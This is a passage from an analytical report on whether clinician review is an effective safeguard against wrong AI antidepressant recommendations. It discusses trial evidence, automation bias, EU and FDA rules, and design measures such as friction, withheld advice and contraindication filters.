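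| PReDicT (Browning and colleagues) | 913 | Whether the current SSRI would work | 55.9% and 51.8% responded, not significant | 65% changed treatment after a warning, against 20% |

### Why patients might benefit when clinicians' scores did not

There is good evidence that the results differ partly because the studies measured different outcomes. PETRUSHKA counted patients who were still taking their tablets. The vignette experiment could not have detected this benefit, because an invented patient can't stop taking a drug. In PETRUSHKA, more patients stayed on their drug at eight weeks although symptoms were about the same, which shows that a benefit on one outcome may not appear on another.

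Preferences and shared choice are a plausible second reason. Fewer patients stopped treatment because of adverse events, which fits this explanation, and a written patient has no preferences to ask about. But every group in the trial that answered the questions about side effects also got the predictions, so the separate contribution of the questions is unknown.

The prescribers differed too. About 93% of the patients in PETRUSHKA's main analysis were in primary care, whereas 89% of the clinicians in the vignette experiment worked in psychiatry. Non-specialists plausibly have more to gain from a ranked list, and the American primary care physicians in Ryan and colleagues' survey readily changed their decisions. However, PETRUSHKA's comparison between care settings is based on 33 patients, and AID-ME's apparent benefit came entirely from psychiatric practices. I think non-specialists probably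 do gain more, but nobody has tested this properly.

Finally, a third of the recommendations in the vignette experiment were deliberately wrong, while none of PETRUSHKA's were. PETRUSHKA ranked only the drugs the clinician had not excluded, and most of these are reasonable for most patients. How much this contributed is conjecture, because nobody knows how often the tool ranked a poor drug first.

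PETRUSHKA's success is not evidence that prescribers catch bad recommendations, because the trial could have come out the same if they had accepted every suggestion without thinking. In HCPLive's *PETRUSHKA Tool Improves Antidepressant Persistence in MDD, With Andrea Cipriani, MD, PhD* (2026), Cipriani himself warned against trusting any such tool automatically, because a prediction may fail for people unlike those whose data were used to build the model. PReDicT gives some reason to share his concern, since its clinicians acted on most warnings from an algorithm that was wrong about four patients in ten.

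## Designing human oversight of treatment recommendations

Developers and hospitals usually answer worries about wrong recommendations by pointing out that a clinician makes the final decision. In this arrangement, usually called human oversight, a person reviews a system's output and can reject it before it takes effect.

Saying that a clinician reviews every recommendation can mean several things. It may mean only that no drug reaches a patient without a prescriber's signature, which a hospital can show from its records. It may mean that the prescriber has the time and information to judge the recommendation. Or it may mean that prescribers catch the bad recommendations, which the experiments so far give good reason to doubt. European and American rules deal mostly with whether clinicians are able to review a recommendation, and neither sets a minimum share of errors that they must catch.

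### What the law expects

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override that output in any particular case. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, especially when the system makes recommendations for people to act on. Under Article 26, organisations that use a high-risk system, such as hospitals, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

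Knowing about a bias is weak protection against it. The clinicians in the antidepressant experiment were about as confident in their choices with wrong advice as with none, so a general warning would not have told them which choice to reconsider. A hospital could probably satisfy much of the wording of Article 14 with a training session and an override button, without measuring how often clinicians override advice when they should.

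Software that recommends drugs is normally a medical device in the EU, and most such devices need an outside assessment before sale, which makes them high-risk under the AI Act. Article 14 doesn't apply to them yet. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards that developers need in order to comply were late. It took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in regulated products. The later date applies to medical software.

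The Commission may now limit some of the Act's requirements where product law already gives equal protection, so the oversight duty for medical devices could still change before 2028. The duty to train staff is also softer, because hospitals and other organisations now have to take measures to support staff's understanding of AI rather than ensure that it is good enough.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the FDA's non-binding guidance, explains which decision support software falls outside that regulation. Under a 2016 law, software is not a device if it meets four criteria: it doesn't analyse medical images or signals, works from ordinary medical information, supports a health professional's decision with recommendations, and lets the professional independently review the basis for them. The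 last criterion is meant to keep the professional from relying primarily on the software.

To let clinicians independently review the basis for a recommendation, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how they built and validated the software and which patients the data came from. The screen should also show the relevant facts about the individual patient, including any missing data. One of the agency's hypothetical examples of software that fails this criterion is a ranked list of depression treatments, based on outcomes in a database of clinical studies and the patient's diagnosis and demographic details. The prescriber has enough time and training, and can see which patient information the software used. But the prescriber can't open the full study reports, and the software neither identifies the studies that best match the patient nor shows the warnings and contraindications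 on the drugs' labels. A nearly identical list of cancer drugs passes because it provides all three.

Software that fails the criterion is still legal, but the FDA regulates it as a device. Software that meets all four criteria is exempt from device regulation, so the possibility of clinician review can take the place of FDA review.

The FDA's criterion concerns what clinicians can see, but the experiments show that this guarantees little about how well they decide. Another of the FDA's examples, software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, fails the criterion partly because the clinician gets no information on the key variables behind the recommendation. A feature-based explanation would supply such information. In the antidepressant experiment, clinicians scored lowest when bad advice came with a feature-based explanation, although the difference from bad advice alone could be chance.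 The FDA says that developers may sometimes need usability testing to find out whether they meet the criterion, but a usability test could show that clinicians understand the screen without showing that they reject bad advice.

Time is the other weak point. The FDA describes automation bias as causing errors of commission, when someone follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, when someone fails to act because no prompt appeared. Software for urgent decisions can't meet the independent review criterion because its users have no time to consider other information. The January 2026 version of the guidance kept this rule, although the FDA dropped time-critical use from the criterion on supporting recommendations (Faruq and Deoras, 2026, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*). Choosing an antidepressant is not urgent in this sense, but a family doctor with a 20-minute appointment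 may have little more time to check a recommendation than a doctor in an emergency. The FDA's depression example assumes that the prescriber has enough time.

### Whether review by a clinician is a safeguard

In *The Limits of Clinician Vigilance as an AI Safety Bulwark* (2024), Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter argue that people are poor at staying alert for occasional errors in a system that is usually right. Suppose, for example, a family doctor starts two patients a week on an antidepressant, using software whose top recommendation is wrong 5% of the time. The doctor would see about five bad recommendations a year, scattered among a hundred, and would seldom find out which they were, because physicians struggle to tell from patients' outcomes that a model is wrong.

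In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) examines 41 such policies and argues that people cannot do what the policies ask of them, so the policies give faulty algorithms undeserved legitimacy. Requiring human review can make a bad system easier to adopt, because the review appears to deal with the risk. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works before they rely on it. His argument may apply less strongly to medicine than to government, where a caseworker may have little information that the algorithm lacks.

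Review also affects who gets the blame. Elish (2019) uses "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed for a failure in a system they had little control over. A psychiatrist who signs a prescription for venlafaxine after the software ranked it first would be in roughly this position, particularly if the hospital allowed no time to check the recommendation.

The main reply is that clinicians have information the model lacks. Patients' preferences about side effects are rarely in the record, and some of the sepsis clinicians wanted to examine the patient before deciding. Primary care clinicians who tried the antidepressant team's own prototype noticed that it had no entry for pregnancy or suicidality, either of which would affect the choice of drug.

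Patients also need someone who can explain the decision and answer for it, and nobody in the room could do that if the software prescribed by itself. None of the critics' arguments requires taking the decision away from the clinician, and Green's remedy puts more responsibility on the institution.

Jacobs and colleagues wrote in 2021 that clinicians would have to cope with imperfect algorithms in practice, but said they were not arguing that clinicians should be "solely responsible" for finding a model's errors or biases. This seems right. Clinicians can reasonably add missing information and make the final decision, but safety claims that rely on them to catch errors should be based on measurements of whether they catch enough.

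Suppose a hospital's software influences 1,000 antidepressant prescriptions a year and ranks a contraindicated drug first in 2% of them, or 20. If prescribers let through 17% of these errors, as the intensive care doctors did with extreme sepsis doses, three or four patients a year get a contraindicated drug. If they let through half, ten patients do. If an automatic check removed nine tenths of the errors before prescribers saw them, only one patient would get a contraindicated drug, even if prescribers let through half of the remaining errors.

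### What primary care clinicians asked for

The antidepressant team's co-design study is the best source on what prescribers want from such software. Jacobs, He and colleagues worked with 14 primary care clinicians from one academic medical centre in two rounds of half-hour video sessions, and changed the prototype between rounds. Ten clinicians took part in the first round and eight in the second, with four taking part in both.

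The clinicians rarely brought up trust. When asked, they said that they couldn't judge during an appointment whether to trust a prediction. They expected to decide once whether to trust the tool, based on randomised trials, a medical society's endorsement or their colleagues' experience, and then use it. They found the chart of features behind each prediction unnecessary. One said that the features felt a bit random and would not change what they did.

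The second prototype therefore replaced the feature chart with a link to a page on how the team had validated the model. Clinicians could compare antidepressants side by side and see the prescribing rules for any drug. They could also add or remove a condition, such as fatigue or poor concentration, and watch the ratings change. For patients with a high predicted risk of dropout, the screen suggested next steps, such as an earlier follow-up visit. Clinicians liked being able to change the conditions to reflect the patient's concerns, and one asked for a printable sheet for patients to take home.

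Involving the patient has a safety benefit that the study did not measure. A patient who sees that a drug can raise blood pressure may mention a heart condition that is missing from the record. Involving patients also takes time and may create legal complications in the United States, where the FDA treats software that makes recommendations to patients as a device. A screen that the clinician shows to the patient may not count as a device, but a version for patients to use at home probably would.

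A single decision to trust the software suits a busy clinic and is a sensible way to decide whether a model is good on average, but it is harder to reconcile with oversight. A clinician who has already decided to trust the model has no particular reason to check each recommendation, and will tend to treat good and bad advice the same way. The accuracy of the clinician and model together then falls between the accuracy of each alone. Jacobs, He and colleagues write that if clinicians have no time to review each prediction, developers have to work out beforehand when the system is likely to err and when it should perhaps not appear at all.

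The exception was when the prototype contradicted what clinicians knew. They became confused, and most abandoned the recommendation. One was puzzled by a high predicted dropout risk for an apparently ordinary, healthy, middle-aged patient. Another saw nortriptyline, an older antidepressant, rated favourably and said this would make them stop and consider whether the patient had bad migraines, which the drug can help.

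In these cases clinicians did want an explanation. The researchers propose giving one on request that contrasts the recommendation with the standard of care. For nortriptyline, it might show that guidelines normally place the drug later and that the model ranked it higher because the record mentions migraine. This is more useful than a list of features because the clinician can check the stated reason against the patient. The researchers had this idea after the second round, so they had not built or tested it. It also depends on the recommendation surprising the clinician, which may not happen with a family doctor who knows few antidepressants.

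As is common in design research, the clinicians were volunteers discussing an invented patient, and the researchers did not measure what they prescribed. The study is good evidence of what would annoy primary care clinicians or go unread, but weak evidence of what would make their prescribing safer.

### When the model and the clinician disagree

Clinicians who disregard surprising advice protect themselves against a bad model but lose the benefit of a good one. In *The Paradox of Dissonant Predictions*, Marwaha, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that a model that outperforms physicians must sometimes contradict them, but that physicians don't know how to use information that conflicts with their own judgment, even when it would lead them to the right answer.

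When clinicians disagree with a model, they need to know how often the model is right in such cases. This can be very different from the model's overall accuracy. Suppose every prescription is either right or wrong, a model is right 90% of the time, and its errors are unrelated to the clinician's. The more accurate the clinician is, the smaller the model's share of the cases in which exactly one of them is right.

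| Clinician's accuracy alone | Cases in 100 where only one is right | Model is the one that is right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 90% |
| 70% | 34 | 79% |
| 85% | 22 | 61% |
| 95% | 14 | 32% |

A family doctor who is right half the time should nearly always defer to this model, while an excellent specialist should usually overrule it, so telling every clinician to trust the software would harm the specialist's decisions. The table also suggests that the psychiatrists' resistance in the antidepressant experiment could have been reasonable if they had good reason to trust their own choices, although they scored low against the expert panel.

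Marwaha and colleagues conclude that algorithms must not only make accurate recommendations but also change physicians' minds when the physicians are wrong. They suggest structured interaction protocols, which set the order of steps for comparing the physician's judgment with the algorithm's. But in a study by Khanna and colleagues, written explanations increased medical students' acceptance of good and bad advice by about the same amount. A protocol is an improvement only if it helps the clinician find out which judgment is wrong, for example by asking for the fact about the patient that would settle it. For venlafaxine, that could be the patient's blood pressure.

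A hospital could estimate its own version of the table by having clinicians choose treatments for invented cases with agreed answers before they see the model's recommendations. It could then tell each group how often the model had been right when it disagreed with clinicians in that group. This information may not change what some clinicians prescribe, since a third of the physicians in the Danish study of antibiotic prescribing barely responded to the AI even though they knew its accuracy.

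### Slowing the decision down

Designers can also make it harder to accept a recommendation without thinking. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this in *To Trust or to Think* by asking 199 people to choose substitutes for ingredients in meals, with advice from a simulated AI. Some participants had to ask for the advice, some had to make their own choice first, and some had to wait for the advice to appear. These designs reduced overreliance compared with simple explanations. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, and the benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

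The participants were members of the public choosing ingredients, which is easier than choosing an antidepressant. The evidence from medicine is indirect. In Xu and colleagues' dermatology study, wrong advice harmed physicians' answers more when they saw it before giving their own. But the British general practitioners all decided first and still followed some wrong advice, so deciding first reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

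Friction also makes people less likely to accept good advice. In the earlier invented example, the clinician alone is right in 50% of cases, and the model's advice can correct the clinician in up to 20% and mislead the clinician in up to 10%. A clinician who accepts half of each kind of advice is right in 50 + 10 − 5 = 55% of cases. If friction cuts the acceptance of bad advice from 50% to 30% and of good advice from 50% to 40%, the clinician is still right in 50 + 8 − 3 = 55% of cases. The software now causes three errors in every 100 prescriptions instead of five, which may be worthwhile, but the average patient is no better off.

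*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2024) reports that time pressure changed how people solving logic puzzles used different kinds of AI assistance. People who tended to rely too much on the AI also used it differently from others. A design that works in an unhurried experiment may therefore not work in a busy clinic.

Having clinicians choose a drug before they see the software's recommendation seems the most practical extra step for psychiatrists, who usually have a drug in mind and can enter it in a few seconds. It suits family doctors less well. Someone who knows only SSRIs will enter an SSRI, and the recommendation will then have to overcome a choice made from habit. The step also fits poorly with shared decisions, because the clinician has to commit to a drug before discussing the options with the patient. Requiring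 it only when a recommendation differs from the guidelines or involves a recorded risk would take less time.

### Showing confidence and withholding weak advice

Software can show how sure it is of a recommendation, though Jacobs and colleagues noted that their experiment had not tested this. Their screens displayed scores, but these were as high for wrong recommendations as for right ones.

A confidence display can help only if the number falls when the model is likely to be wrong. Khanna and colleagues' results are encouraging on this point, because students who saw the model's probabilities did better when the advice was wrong than those who saw a single answer. Antidepressant models may not be able to provide such a signal, since those that Hughes and colleagues built were little help in telling which drug would suit a given patient. Accurate confidence figures from such models would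 be nearly the same for every drug. That would be useful to know, but prescribers might then see little reason to use the software.

The co-design team learned from its clinical collaborators that a patient's dropout risk meant little unless clinicians could see how other patients scored, so the team included a graph of the distribution in the second prototype.

Withholding advice goes further, by showing nothing when the model is unsure. Suppose a model that is right 67% of the time, just below the break-even rate calculated earlier, can sort its cases into a confident half, where it is right 80% of the time, and an unsure half, where it is right 54%. If clinicians respond as they did in the antidepressant experiment, showing all the advice changes their average score by about −0.001. Showing only the confident half changes it by

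0.5 × (0.80 × 0.027 − 0.20 × 0.058) = +0.005

Withholding advice turns a tiny loss into a tiny gain. The benefit would be larger for clinicians who follow advice more readily, such as the American primary care physicians, because bad advice does them more harm.

The main risk of withholding advice selectively is the error of omission. Prescribers could take an empty screen to mean that nothing is wrong, as the medical students did when a prescribing system failed to warn them of a dangerous drug. The software should therefore show that it has no recommendation and why, for instance because the record contains no blood pressure reading. Withholding advice selectively is a reasonable idea, but there is no direct evidence for it because none of the prescribing experiments described so far did so.

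### Automatic contraindication checks

A computer is a better safeguard than an alert clinician against errors that break a known rule. The FDA includes software that warns of drug interactions and drug-disease conflicts among the kinds of support that can fall outside device regulation. Its example is a warning against prescribing certain beta-blockers to a patient with asthma. A similar rule would remove venlafaxine from the list of recommendations for a patient with hypertensive heart disease, or put a warning beside it.

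A warning works only if the clinician reads it and acts on it, and Jacobs, He and colleagues cite studies in which clinicians ignored or overrode alerts that came at inconvenient moments. A filter that excludes drugs before the model ranks them doesn't depend on the clinician noticing an alert. PETRUSHKA has a similar exclusion step, but the clinician does the excluding.

Filters also have drawbacks. A drug that is a poor choice for most patients with a condition may be the best one for a particular patient, so prescribers need a way to see what the filter has removed and restore it. A filter also works only if the record contains the diagnosis, and it can't detect a drug that suits the diagnosis but is worse than the alternatives. Clinicians who know a filter is running may check recommendations less carefully. If the filter removes half of the bad recommendations, prescribers would have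 to become twice as likely to accept the remaining bad ones before the benefit disappeared, which seems unlikely but can be measured.

Of the options here, the automatic check has the strongest case for antidepressants, because all three published examples of wrong recommendations in the experiment broke rules that developers could have written in advance. But the experiment did not include such a check. The heuristic-based explanation displayed similar rules and had the highest score of the four with bad advice, but the difference could have been due to chance.

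### What to test before counting on the clinician

A hospital, developer or regulator that wants to count clinician review as a safeguard should test the following on invented patients before clinicians use the software for real ones.

- How often do prescribers accept wrong recommendations, and how often right ones? In the antidepressant experiment, the overall average with advice was almost identical to the baseline and hid a loss of accuracy when the advice was wrong. Prescribers should choose a drug for each case without advice as well, to show who actually switched.
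- Do they catch the errors that the model really makes? The intensive care doctors would have stopped most unsafe doses, but those doses were extreme. The test should use the model's own mistakes, including plausible drugs with a less obvious drawback.
- Do the intended users catch them? The antidepressant experiment tested mostly psychiatrists, but most mental health care starts in primary care.
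- Does the result hold within a normal appointment? The clinicians in the co-design study said that they had no time to judge individual predictions, and the FDA's criterion assumes that they do.
- Does each part of the screen help people reject bad advice? Explanations increased medical students' acceptance of good and bad recommendations alike, so the comparison needs a version of the software without them.
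- What happens when the record is incomplete, or when the software gives no advice or warning? Medical students missed more prescribing errors when an alert system stayed silent than when they had no system.
- Do the results rest on behaviour? The test should count prescriptions, because clinicians in the antidepressant experiment rated even wrong recommendations as fairly useful.
- Is the error rate low enough, by a limit chosen in advance? If prescribers accept none of 59 wrong recommendations, the hospital can be 95% confident that they would accept fewer than 5%, provided that the decisions are independent. Several answers from the same prescriber count for less, so a real test needs more of them. Patient trials cannot do this job, because one the size of PETRUSHKA would miss rare harms.
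- Does the safeguard last? Physicians mostly failed to learn from patients' recoveries that a system was wrong, and a language model's recommendations can shift without any visible change to the model. Prescribers should repeat the test after some months of use and after every update.
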